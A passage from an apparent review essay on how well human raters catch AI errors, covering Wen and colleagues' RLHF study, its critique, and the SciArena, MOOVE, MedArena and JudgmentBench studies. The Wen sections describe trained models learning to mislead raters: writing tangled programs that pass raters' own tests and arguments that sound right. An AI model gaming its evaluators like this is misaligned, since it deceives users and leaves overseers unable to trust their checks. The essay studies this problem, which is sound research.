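Raters of programs often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, but it also wrote more tangled programs, with fewer functions and more nested conditions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. One wrong program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all four tests that its rater wrote, and the rater was certain it was correct. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the rater's first test.

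As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other copies of the models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, because the training had not rewarded persuasion.

### When a check takes longer than the time allowed

One of the texts takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the readers had three minutes. Reading skill helps little with the 3,000 words they don't have time to read. A rater will probably search for the passages that the argument mentions, and a selective argument mentions only the passages that support it.

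Pang and colleagues' work on the original questions suggests that time makes a large difference. They gave crowdworkers 40 seconds to search a text and five more seconds to choose among four answers. On half the questions, most of these workers failed to choose the right answer. Other crowdworkers read the whole text with no time limit, and their majority vote was right on 93.5% of all questions and on 89.1% of the half that most of the hurried workers had missed.

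These percentages somewhat overstate the unhurried workers' skill, because earlier unhurried workers had set the official answers and Pang and colleagues had discarded questions on which those workers disagreed. The workers also saw no AI argument that could mislead them. Still, it is striking that crowdworkers with enough time did so well, since screened teachers and editors later did poorly on questions from the same collection.

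The unhurried workers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions, or about three minutes per question, the same as Wen and colleagues' readers. But they read the text once and used it for all 20 questions. A developer could therefore make checking much cheaper by giving one rater many answers about the same document, instead of a new document every three minutes.

A simple model separates skill from time. Suppose raters can catch an error only if they can reach it before time runs out, and that skill is the chance of recognising an error once they reach it. Then:

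false positive rate = 1 − (share of wrong answers with a reachable error × skill)

If the programmers' skill was 90% (an invented figure), their false positive rates imply that they could reach an error in about 78% of wrong programs before RLHF and 58% after. With perfect skill and the same reach, they would still accept 42% of the trained model's wrong programs. That is below the actual 48% but above the roughly 30% they accepted before RLHF, so in this example perfect skill would offset only part of the increase.

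Expertise can also allow a rater to check more. A pharmacist may know the maximum dose of a drug that a lay rater would have to look up, and a veteran programmer may see at once which input will break a program. Expertise should therefore help most when raters can check an answer using what they already know, and less when they have to open a source or run a long calculation. Even an attorney has to find and read a judgment to confirm that the court said what an answer quotes.

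The share of errors that experts catch can also change once training begins. If their votes become the reward, training penalizes the errors they catch but not the ones they miss. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on a related theoretical paper, links this kind of result to partial observability, in which raters see only part of what they are judging. Training on expert votes could remove more errors than training on lay votes, while a growing share of the remaining errors falls in places experts have no time to inspect. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, because they never trained a model on experts' votes.

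### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues attributed their result to standard RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. In the reading task, neither reward model was given the story, so neither could check an answer against it. The model in training received only the opening, cut off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86 to 89% of the cut versions didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound right.

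Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the basic pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, which rose while accuracy slipped. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

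They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs suggests other causes as well. When they removed the full story again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The model or the prompts must have made some difference, and they didn't test these separately. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, but a model could still be learning to persuade while its accuracy stays flat.

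The objections to the programming task are weaker. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun that task or repeat any of the human judging.

In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they made the rewards flawed on purpose but did not intend the models to deceive people. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

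The last point is only partly convincing. A judge who never sees the story is much worse off than one who has three minutes with it, as the human readers did. The task-specific reward was also based on verdicts from people with no time limit, so the experiment can't show that hurried labels produce misleading models. The paper didn't disclose that the story was missing. A reader commenting on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, complains that later papers cited the result as a natural example of misalignment.

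The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, at least for reading. But however the wrong answers were produced, screened readers who had the full text and a reason to be accurate approved about two-thirds of them.

### Varying the time, the tools and the pay

Wen and colleagues tested only one level of skill and one time limit on each task, so they couldn't measure how much the programmers' training helped or how many mistakes the time limit caused. They list the lack of a lay comparison group as a limitation. Later experiments partly address the lack of an untimed group, though none has repeated the original study without the time limit.

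The closest test with domain experts comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on screen. Each time, the participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

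Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). Those totals include estimates where the AI was right, so wrong advice must have succeeded more often than 7% of the time. The overturned estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (28 percentage points against 19), but with 19 cases in each condition the difference could be chance. There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI in general. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it).

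Experience had the opposite effect. Rosbach and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, pathologists with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower on the same scale than those with less than five. That difference is three times the size of the countdown's effect, although the least experienced group had only two participants. It suggests that experienced pathologists are more resistant to the AI's advice, but relying less on the advice helps only when it is wrong, and on average the advice made the estimates more accurate.

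Spending more time doesn't always improve checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected an AI system's suggestions spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong. Those who took longer overall more often changed things that were already right. But the annotators chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been less sure of themselves.

Every form of AI assistance slowed the raters who checked facts in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), and plain search results slowed them most. A bonus also slowed them. A developer who supplies such tools without extending the time limit may therefore lose much of the benefit.

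Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who had much more time but no expertise. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They answered 73 to 74% of the questions correctly, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have given them 75%.

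Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 freelancers a $15 bonus for every correct answer and let them go past 20 minutes. Few used the extra time, and the group's confidence in wrong answers still grew. A smaller bonus in an earlier experiment, with about seven minutes per question, had no significant effect either. Everyone in the main experiment had roughly the same time for research, so it can't show how a longer or shorter limit would have affected the results. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether extra time helps or harms raters who start out believing the wrong answer.

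Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show whether raters do better when they work out their own answer before reading the AI's.

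## Researchers voting on answers to scientific questions

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built SciArena, a similar site for questions about the scientific literature, and recruited researchers to vote on it. They also estimated how much length and citations swayed the votes, so their results allow a rough comparison between researchers and the public.

### The site and its voters

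In the first phase, 102 researchers cast 13,204 votes. Each had written at least two peer-reviewed papers, used AI tools for literature work, and completed an hour of training. All were doctoral or other graduate students: 42 in engineering, 28 in the natural sciences, 16 in healthcare, and 16 in the humanities and social sciences. A January 2026 update reports a total of 20,832 votes, but that figure includes votes from the public.

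These students are experts on questions in their own field, but they didn't necessarily know the answers. About 35% of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and another 47% asked about the state of the art or open problems in a field. A student of optical engineering who asks how freeform surfaces affect lens design may know a lot about optics and still not know the answer.

For each question, the site retrieves 30 extracts from papers and gives them to two models drawn at random from a pool of 23. Each model writes an answer with citations. Another model then removes formatting such as bold type and moves each citation to the end of its sentence. The researcher picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both.

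Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a similar field judge 400 of the pairs, and the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. If both voters were equally reliable and their mistakes were independent, 82% agreement would mean that each picked the better answer about 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The figures suggest that the researchers voted with care, but they don't show that the researchers were right, because raters who always chose the longer answer would agree 100% of the time.

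### Length and the number of citations

Zhao and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with a style term. They compared their length coefficient with those from three open sites, and their citation coefficients only with Search Arena's. Li and colleagues, who introduced the style term in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), reported a length coefficient of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. The coefficient for Vision Arena, a site for models that handle images as well as text, is 0.27. On Search Arena, the public compares models that search the web and cite what they find. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes there in seven weeks. The users came from 136 countries, and their most common topics were technology comparisons, market analysis and characters from entertainment.

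| Style coefficient | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | – | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer wins 58% of the votes on Search Arena and 54% on SciArena. An answer that is one unit higher in number of citations wins 55% and 51%, respectively. With about 12,000 decisive votes, chance alone would typically move a SciArena coefficient by about 0.02, so the researchers' preference for more citations is hard to distinguish from no preference.

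### Citations that do not support the claim

Both teams used a language model to check whether each cited source supported the claim attached to it. Miroyan and colleagues did this for about 800 conversations and Zhao and colleagues for 3,000 votes. On Search Arena, users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some of these citations were only loosely related to the claim, and in other cases the claim departed slightly from what the source said, which a reader would notice only by opening the page. (Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.)

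Researchers on SciArena tend to vote against answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations. An answer with one more unit of them wins 46% of the votes, whereas on Search Arena an answer with one more unit of irrelevant citations wins 57%.

Voters rewarded good citations and penalised bad ones, which is the strongest sign of resistance in the SciArena data. Inattention can't produce that pattern, but it could explain the low figures for length and citation count as well as judgement could, since random votes pull every coefficient towards zero. A preference for irrelevant citations is also harder to defend than a preference for length, because a longer answer may really be better.

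The difference matters for training. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two answers that differ only in that the worse one has one more unit of unsupported citations. With the optimisation strength from the earlier example (β = 5), training on Search Arena's votes would raise the worse answer's share from 50% to 80%, while training on SciArena's votes would lower it to 32%.

That is the right direction, but 32% is still a lot of bad citations. The penalty for a unit of unsupported citations was almost equal to the reward for a unit of supporting ones, so adding equal amounts of both would barely hurt an answer. SciArena has no answer key, so its votes can't show how often the researchers preferred a wrong answer.

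### How far the sites are comparable

Chatbot Arena, Search Arena and SciArena probably measure features in the same unit. LMSYS (Chatbot Arena) takes the relative difference between two answers and normalises it, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation. Miroyan and colleagues (Search Arena) cite that method and also use normalised differences. Zhao and colleagues (SciArena) follow earlier work of the same kind.

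Even so, the same normalisation gives a different unit on each site, because the spread of the answers differs. As an invented example, suppose the relative difference in length has a standard deviation of 0.3 on Search Arena and 0.15 on SciArena, where both models work from the same 30 extracts. Undoing the normalisation gives 0.334 / 0.3 = 1.1 for the public and 0.141 / 0.15 = 0.9 for the researchers. The two groups would then favour longer answers about equally, although one published coefficient is more than twice the other. Zhao and colleagues compare the published figures directly. This objection doesn't apply to the result on irrelevant citations, because changing the unit can't turn a positive coefficient into a negative one.

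The length coefficient also varies with the kind of question. For simple factual questions on Search Arena, it was 0.156, less than half the figure for all questions and close to SciArena's. Few of SciArena's questions seem to be of that kind, so the mix of questions probably doesn't explain its low coefficient. But the Search Arena result shows that the coefficient can halve even when the public is voting.

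Several things besides the voters were different. SciArena's answers had a standard format, came from different models and drew on scholarly papers instead of web pages. Its voters had an hour of training, which may have taught them to check citations. To isolate the effect of expertise, someone would have to give crowdworkers the same training and pairs of answers.

The citation result also has weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues merged irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the result could come from researchers who strongly disliked contradicting citations but were indifferent to irrelevant ones. The two teams also used different models to label the citations. Finally, an answer that misses the point of the question will tend to cite irrelevant papers, and a researcher may reject it for missing the point without looking at its citations.

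The coefficients also leave out cues that nobody measured. OpenAI's o3 topped the SciArena ranking by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes comparing it with other leading models and attributed its success to detail, precise terminology, clear structure and broad coverage. These can be real merits, but they can also make a wrong answer look as if an expert wrote it.

### Separating citations from content

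In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues re-analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, leaving out ties and answers without citations. Their formula combined several features, including how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, and let the effects vary between models, subjects and types of question. For comparison, they analysed 169 votes from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 31 PhD-level raters.

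The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when one feature increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.55 | −6.47 |
| Diversity of citations | +1.78 | +11.65 |
| Length | −1.21 (not significant) | +21.41 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.21 | −0.22 (not significant) |

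Hou and colleagues conclude that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them. However, the researchers who voted seem to have disliked repeated citations more than long reference lists. Hou and colleagues measure diversity as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each. The negative effect of citation count comes from comparisons like this one, in which the extra citations add no diversity. Citing additional papers raises both diversity and citation count, so the two effects at least partly cancel out.

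The change in the length result is more informative. In the original analysis, one more unit of length added about 3.5 percentage points. When Hou and colleagues held content and citations constant, the effect was slightly negative and consistent with zero (plausible range −3.4 to +1.0). The researchers who voted apparently liked longer answers because they contained more, not because they were long. This may also explain some of the public's preference for long answers on Search Arena, since Miroyan and colleagues made no such correction.

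Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same SciArena pairs. For three of them, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 to 11 percentage points. The answers therefore varied enough in length to sway a judge who was sensitive to it, so the researchers' indifference to length can't be due only to the answers being similar. This partly addresses the concern about units, although language models are no substitute for a group of lay raters.

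The ResearchQA raters did favour longer answers by a large margin. However, all 169 pairs compared the same two models, and the formula did not account for which model wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the formula would count the effect of their quality as an effect of length. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the raters, the procedure and the answers explain the gap between the datasets, but they leave the question open, so the SciArena result on length may not hold for other researchers. They also warn that experts can judge citations lazily or by rule of thumb, and recommend giving raters a rubric for citations or tools that show the relevant passage in the source.

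### Literature reviews with long reference lists

*OmniScientist* (2025) appears to contradict these findings. It describes ScienceArena, a voting site separate from SciArena, which compares AI systems built for research. The voters were invited PhD students and faculty members, so they were at least as senior as SciArena's. The questions came from a broader group of users.

When the voters compared literature reviews, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect", especially when one review had far more than the other. Reviews with many citations, even those that discussed each paper only briefly, tended to beat reviews that covered fewer papers in greater depth. The researchers behind the site call this a visual bias, in which voters take frequent references as a sign of expertise and wide reading.

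Their evidence is much thinner than SciArena's. They describe the pattern and illustrate it with individual cases, but give no coefficients or vote counts. They also don't separate the effect of citation count from the effects of length or the quality of the system that wrote the review. In their main example, the review with fewer citations had only five, and a scientist could reasonably reject a literature review for covering so few papers.

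The tasks also differ, since finding the relevant papers is much of the purpose of a literature review, while only 4% of SciArena's questions asked for papers. A longer reference list in a review also usually means more distinct papers, and the SciArena researchers rewarded diversity too. ScienceArena's voters did not prefer longer answers in every task. When they compared peer reviews of a paper, they favoured concise ones, and once rejected a 7,256-word review for another less than a quarter as long.

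The two sets of results would conflict only if ScienceArena's voters rewarded citations that added nothing to the review. They may have, since reviews that barely discussed their sources did well, but even a brief mention can point a reader to a paper worth reading.

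## Physicians voting on medical answers

The researchers on SciArena only voted on answers, but clinicians on the MOOVE platform (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) also score each answer for safety and accuracy. The clinicians compare two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 of these comparisons, from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, and concluded that clinicians' preferences are "a poor proxy" for safety. MedArena, a smaller American site, has no safety scores, but its operators estimated how length and formatting affect the votes. Both sites admit only clinicians, so the voters are experts in medicine, though not necessarily in the specialty a question concerns.

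### Votes and safety scores from the same clinicians

The clinicians on MOOVE scored answers from −2 to +2 on each criterion of a rubric, including harmlessness (the answer avoids dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (its facts are right and in line with current guidelines). A score of −1 means the answer has notable problems that could mislead a reader, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both scores as failures.

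They compared each vote with the same clinician's scores, using two measures. The safety contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also counts ties. Only 5,168 of the comparisons had all the necessary data. The two middle columns of the table follow from the published rates by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction rate) | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored higher | Chosen answer scored no higher (non-informativeness rate) |
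|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 41.5% |

Clinicians' votes rarely contradict their own scores outright. When clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they voted for the one they scored as safer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). For accuracy, the figure is 97%.

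The non-informativeness rates are high because ties are common, but a tie isn't an error. If both answers are perfectly safe, a clinician has to choose on other grounds. Flawless judges who compared only equally safe answers would have a non-informativeness rate of 100%.

Ties are more worrying when both answers are unsafe than when both are safe, but the published rates don't separate the two. The paper's ranking gives a rough limit, since no model listed there failed on harmlessness in more than 18% of ratings. If the 5,168 comparisons resemble the rest, pairs in which both answers failed make up at most 18 of the 42 percentage points of ties. In the other ties, neither answer had a problem serious enough to count as a failure.

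In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the criteria, so something else must have decided those votes. That may have been a useful feature, such as a clearer dosing schedule, or one that only looked good.

### One impression behind many scores

The halo effect could also explain the low contradiction rates. In medical examinations, this effect occurs when an examiner's general impression of a student influences the scores for separate skills, as *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes. Clinicians on MOOVE may have decided which answer they liked and then scored it higher on everything. If so, they would almost never contradict themselves, whether or not the answer was safer. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they reported more factual errors in answers that belonged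 to a different question.

Consistent with this account, Elhassan and colleagues report that answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored worse on the other criteria, including clinical reasoning and asking for missing context. They take this to mean that bad answers tend to be bad in several ways, which is also plausible. General impressions are often right, which is why *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview scores, distinguishes valid from invalid halos.

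The two disagreement measures use only the voter's own scores. Scores from a second clinician would help, because one person's impression can't directly affect another person's scores. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) does report agreement between clinicians on MOOVE. Two or more clinicians reviewed 1,325 of the pairs and were unanimous on 576 (43%). For two clinicians judging the same pair, Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 means chance agreement. Agreement was probably low partly because many of the cases were meant to be hard.

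Physicians' agreement on safety was low even when they all preferred the same answer. On the 576 unanimous pairs, kappa was 0.31 on which answer was safer, 0.51 on which was clinically sounder and 0.62 on which suited the situation better. Frequent ties may have lowered the safety figure, since kappa tends to be low when most judgements fall into one category. Even so, a single clinician's harmlessness score is a rough standard, because votes that match the voter's own safety scores 93% of the time may match a colleague's much less often.

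### What predicted the votes

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from the differences between the two answers. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the differences into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does. They fitted it separately to three groups of features and measured how well each group predicted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

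pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features / log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gave to the clinicians' actual choices. Without any features, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance, so a pseudo-R² of 0 means that the features predict no better than a coin toss. A value of 1 means that they predict every vote with certainty. The last column of the table converts pseudo-R² into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the formula gave to the clinician's choice, which equals 0.5^(1 − pseudo-R²).

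| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Length, clarity and completeness predict the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness do. Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features and the second safety, and conclude that surface features outweigh safety. Surface features account for 51.6% of the summed pseudo-R² of the three groups, and safety accounts for 48.3%.

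The two groups of features overlap heavily. The two main figures add up to 1.139, but all the features together reach only 0.731. About 0.41 could therefore be credited to either group, because the answers that clinicians scored as clearer and more complete were often also scored as safer and more accurate. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by 0.14. So each group adds some predictive power to the other, and the difference between their added contributions is small.

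"Surface" is also a misleading name for this group, because an answer that leaves out a necessary test is medically worse. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 29 physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases drawn from real consultations, then compared AI systems' advice with those ratings. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A clinician who prefers complete answers may therefore be choosing safer ones.

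The clarity and completeness scores also came from the clinicians who voted, so their general impression of an answer could have influenced those scores. Length is the only feature in the group that nobody had to judge. Preferred answers on MOOVE tended to be longer, but the paper reports no separate pseudo-R² for length, so we can't tell from the regression how much length alone affected the votes.

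Refusals and escalations (answers that decline to advise, or send the case to someone else) predicted almost nothing about how clinicians voted. Clinicians may still care about caution, because these answers were too rare to explain many votes. In the paper's breakdowns, at most about 7% of answers contained either one.

Elhassan and colleagues repeated the regression within each specialty. The share they assign to surface features ranged from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. They say this confirms that expert knowledge "does not attenuate" the appeal of fluent answers. But all the raters were clinicians, so the comparison can't show whether expertise reduces that appeal. Testing that would require lay raters to vote on the same pairs.

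### Popular models and dangerous models

Part of the case against preference concerns the ranking of models rather than individual votes. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, yet gave its answers a failing score for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, the highest rate among the 12 models listed. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with 7.2% for a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in the preference ranking. The two models' preference scores are so close that GPT-OSS-120B would be expected to win only 52% of the votes between them. The ranking did not reflect a large difference in safety, but clinicians only slightly preferred the less safe model.

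Across the 12 models, the published table implies a correlation of about 0.06 between rank in preference and rank in harmlessness failures, which is practically none. (A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which the table doesn't reproduce.)

However, the models didn't all face the same cases. Five of them also interpreted images of electrocardiograms, and 90% of the answers in that category failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Those five models have the highest failure rates for accuracy, from 26% to 42%, while none of the others exceeds 18.4%. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to decide which models are more dangerous.

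Differences between cases matter because a vote only compares a model's answer with a rival's, while a failure rate measures how often the model's own answers fail. For example, a hypothetical model might answer only ECG questions and misread most of them, but still beat its rivals 60% of the time because their errors were worse. It would rank high in preference and have a very high failure rate, even though no clinician chose the more dangerous answer.

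The failure rates are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere, the paper reports harmlessness failure rates of 22% on short cases and 37% on long ones, yet no listed model exceeds 18% overall. If the higher rates are right, ties between two unsafe answers could be more common than the earlier limit allows.

### What a model would learn from these votes

Developers already train models on votes like these. The university hospital in Lausanne, CHUV, collected more than 12,500 evaluations from 241 clinicians and used them to align and test a medical model with 70 billion parameters.

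The strongest case for Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion starts from the fact that a preferred answer may still be unsafe. Even if every vote went to the safer answer, a hospital could not learn from a ranking how often a model's advice would harm someone. Training on the votes adds a risk that the contradiction rate does not measure, because a reward model also learns from pairs whose answers are equally safe. If clarity decides those votes, the model learns to reward clarity and also does so when safety differs. Suppose it gives 1 point for each grade of safety and 0.5 for each grade of clarity. An answer that is one grade less safe but three grades clearer then scores half a point higher and wins 62% of the time. Hard optimisation would favour such answers. If the clinicians' general impression of an answer influenced their scores for it, preference and safety conflict more than the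 contradiction rates suggest.

Physicians' votes can be useful for training even if they measure safety poorly. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer more than nine times in ten. The qualities that compete with safety in the regression are mostly ones medical advice should have. Judged by the clinicians' own scores, light training on these votes would probably make a model safer, although its rank would not show how safe it had become.

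On this evidence, "a poor proxy" fairly describes a preference ranking but is too harsh for the individual votes. It is harder to say whether the votes are good enough to train on, because MOOVE has no answer key. If a clinician believed a plausible error, they would score that answer as accurate and vote for it, and the vote would count as a success in the analysis.

As a partial remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse any vote that contradicts the clinician's own score for harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the ranking. At the published contradiction rates, this reverses at most about 6% of votes, but it changed the rank of several models. A developer who already collects such scores could correct preference data in the same way with little extra work. The correction doesn't change ties, though, and it can't fix errors that the clinician didn't notice.

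### Longer answers and bold text on MedArena

MedArena follows the design of Chatbot Arena, but voters must sign in through Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, or give other credentials. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 votes that 357 clinicians had cast on 12 commercial models by November 2025. More than 84% of those who stated their credentials were physicians, and the others included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Most had at least five years of licensed experience. The clinicians asked their own questions, and they could prefer either answer, declare a tie or reject both.

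Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, 15% more than the median of 3,804 for the others. This comparison doesn't account for which model wrote each answer, so Wu and colleagues added five style features to the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column of the table applies to two equally strong models.

| Feature | Style coefficient | Plausible range | Chance of winning with one more unit |
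|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations (any or none) | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |

Length is no longer statistically significant in this analysis, but 1,571 votes are too few to rule out an effect. The plausible range includes both the public's coefficient of 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and the researchers' 0.141 on SciArena, so the result would not show that clinicians are less drawn to length than the public is, even if the three sites' units were comparable.

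The effect of bold text remained significant. Bolding words doesn't make the advice more correct, so this is the clearest sign in either dataset that a surface feature sways clinicians. But it is only an association, and bold text and lists tend to appear in the same answers, which makes their effects hard to separate. An answer with one more unit of both gains only 0.23 points, enough for 56% of the votes, so formatting as a whole seems to matter less than the figure for bold text suggests.

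An earlier account, Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), describes the same pattern in about the first 1,200 votes. The later analysis covers that period and more, so the two are not independent tests.

Adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking of the models. Scores before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues conclude that superficial style doesn't drive the ranking. However, if a model wins because it always writes at length, the formula attributes those wins to the model's strength.

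The speed of the votes may help explain why bold text matters. Clinicians took a median of 55 seconds and an average of two and a half minutes to evaluate a pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total about 1,300 words, which take around five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but most probably skimmed. Bold text shows a skimming reader where to look, and errors in the plain text are easy to miss.

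### The reasons clinicians gave

Clinicians explained only 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations praised an answer's depth and detail, and about a fifth praised its accuracy. Accuracy can't decide a vote when both answers are accurate, so clinicians could cite detail more often without valuing it above accuracy. The reasons also varied with the task. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clarity and presentation, which a clinician should care about when writing to a patient.

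The explanations about accuracy were the most detailed, and some showed specialist knowledge. One voter confirmed that a model had correctly identified a sign of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue, and pointed out that the other model had described a structure that wasn't there. Another noticed that an answer cited a reference that doesn't exist.

One voter judged that both models had misread an image, and that one had mistaken brain tissue for liver. MedArena lets voters reject both answers. A site that required a choice would have recorded one of the two false diagnoses as the better answer. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive wrong answers could win too many votes, but without an answer key they can't say how often this happened.

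### Agreement and confidence

Neither team measured sycophancy. MedArena would be a good place to study it, because the clinicians voted on answers to their own questions. Someone would have to sort the questions by whether they stated a belief, and the answers by whether they agreed with that belief.

Neither team isolated assertiveness either. MOOVE's score for uncertainty management comes closest to measuring it, and the chosen answer scored lower than the other answer in only 4.0% of votes. But that score measures how well an answer handles uncertainty, not how certain it sounds. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that clinicians' agreement on a similar MOOVE criterion, appropriate confidence, had a kappa of only 0.40, even on pairs where everyone preferred the same answer. A clinician who believed a confidently stated error would also think the confidence was appropriate.

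## Attorneys comparing legal drafts

The clinicians on MOOVE and MedArena voted on answers of whatever length the models wrote, so their votes can't fully separate length from content. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more control in *JudgmentBench* because they generated the legal drafts, at three intended levels of quality, for 51 practising attorneys to judge. In a follow-up, they made the weaker draft the longer one. The attorneys had a median of 10 years' experience and could skip tasks outside their field, so they count as domain experts. The study had no lay raters, so it can show how far length sways attorneys but not whether they resist it better than crowdworkers do.

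### Three intended levels of quality

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. They include revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and outlining objections to a subpoena. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every draft. The instructions for each draft set a single grade ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance.

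"Better" therefore means that the model was told to write a better draft. This is a weaker standard than a planted error, because a draft meant to be intermediate can turn out well. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared drafts from neighbouring levels and preferred the higher level in only 69 of 100 pairs in one comparison and 67 of 100 in the other.

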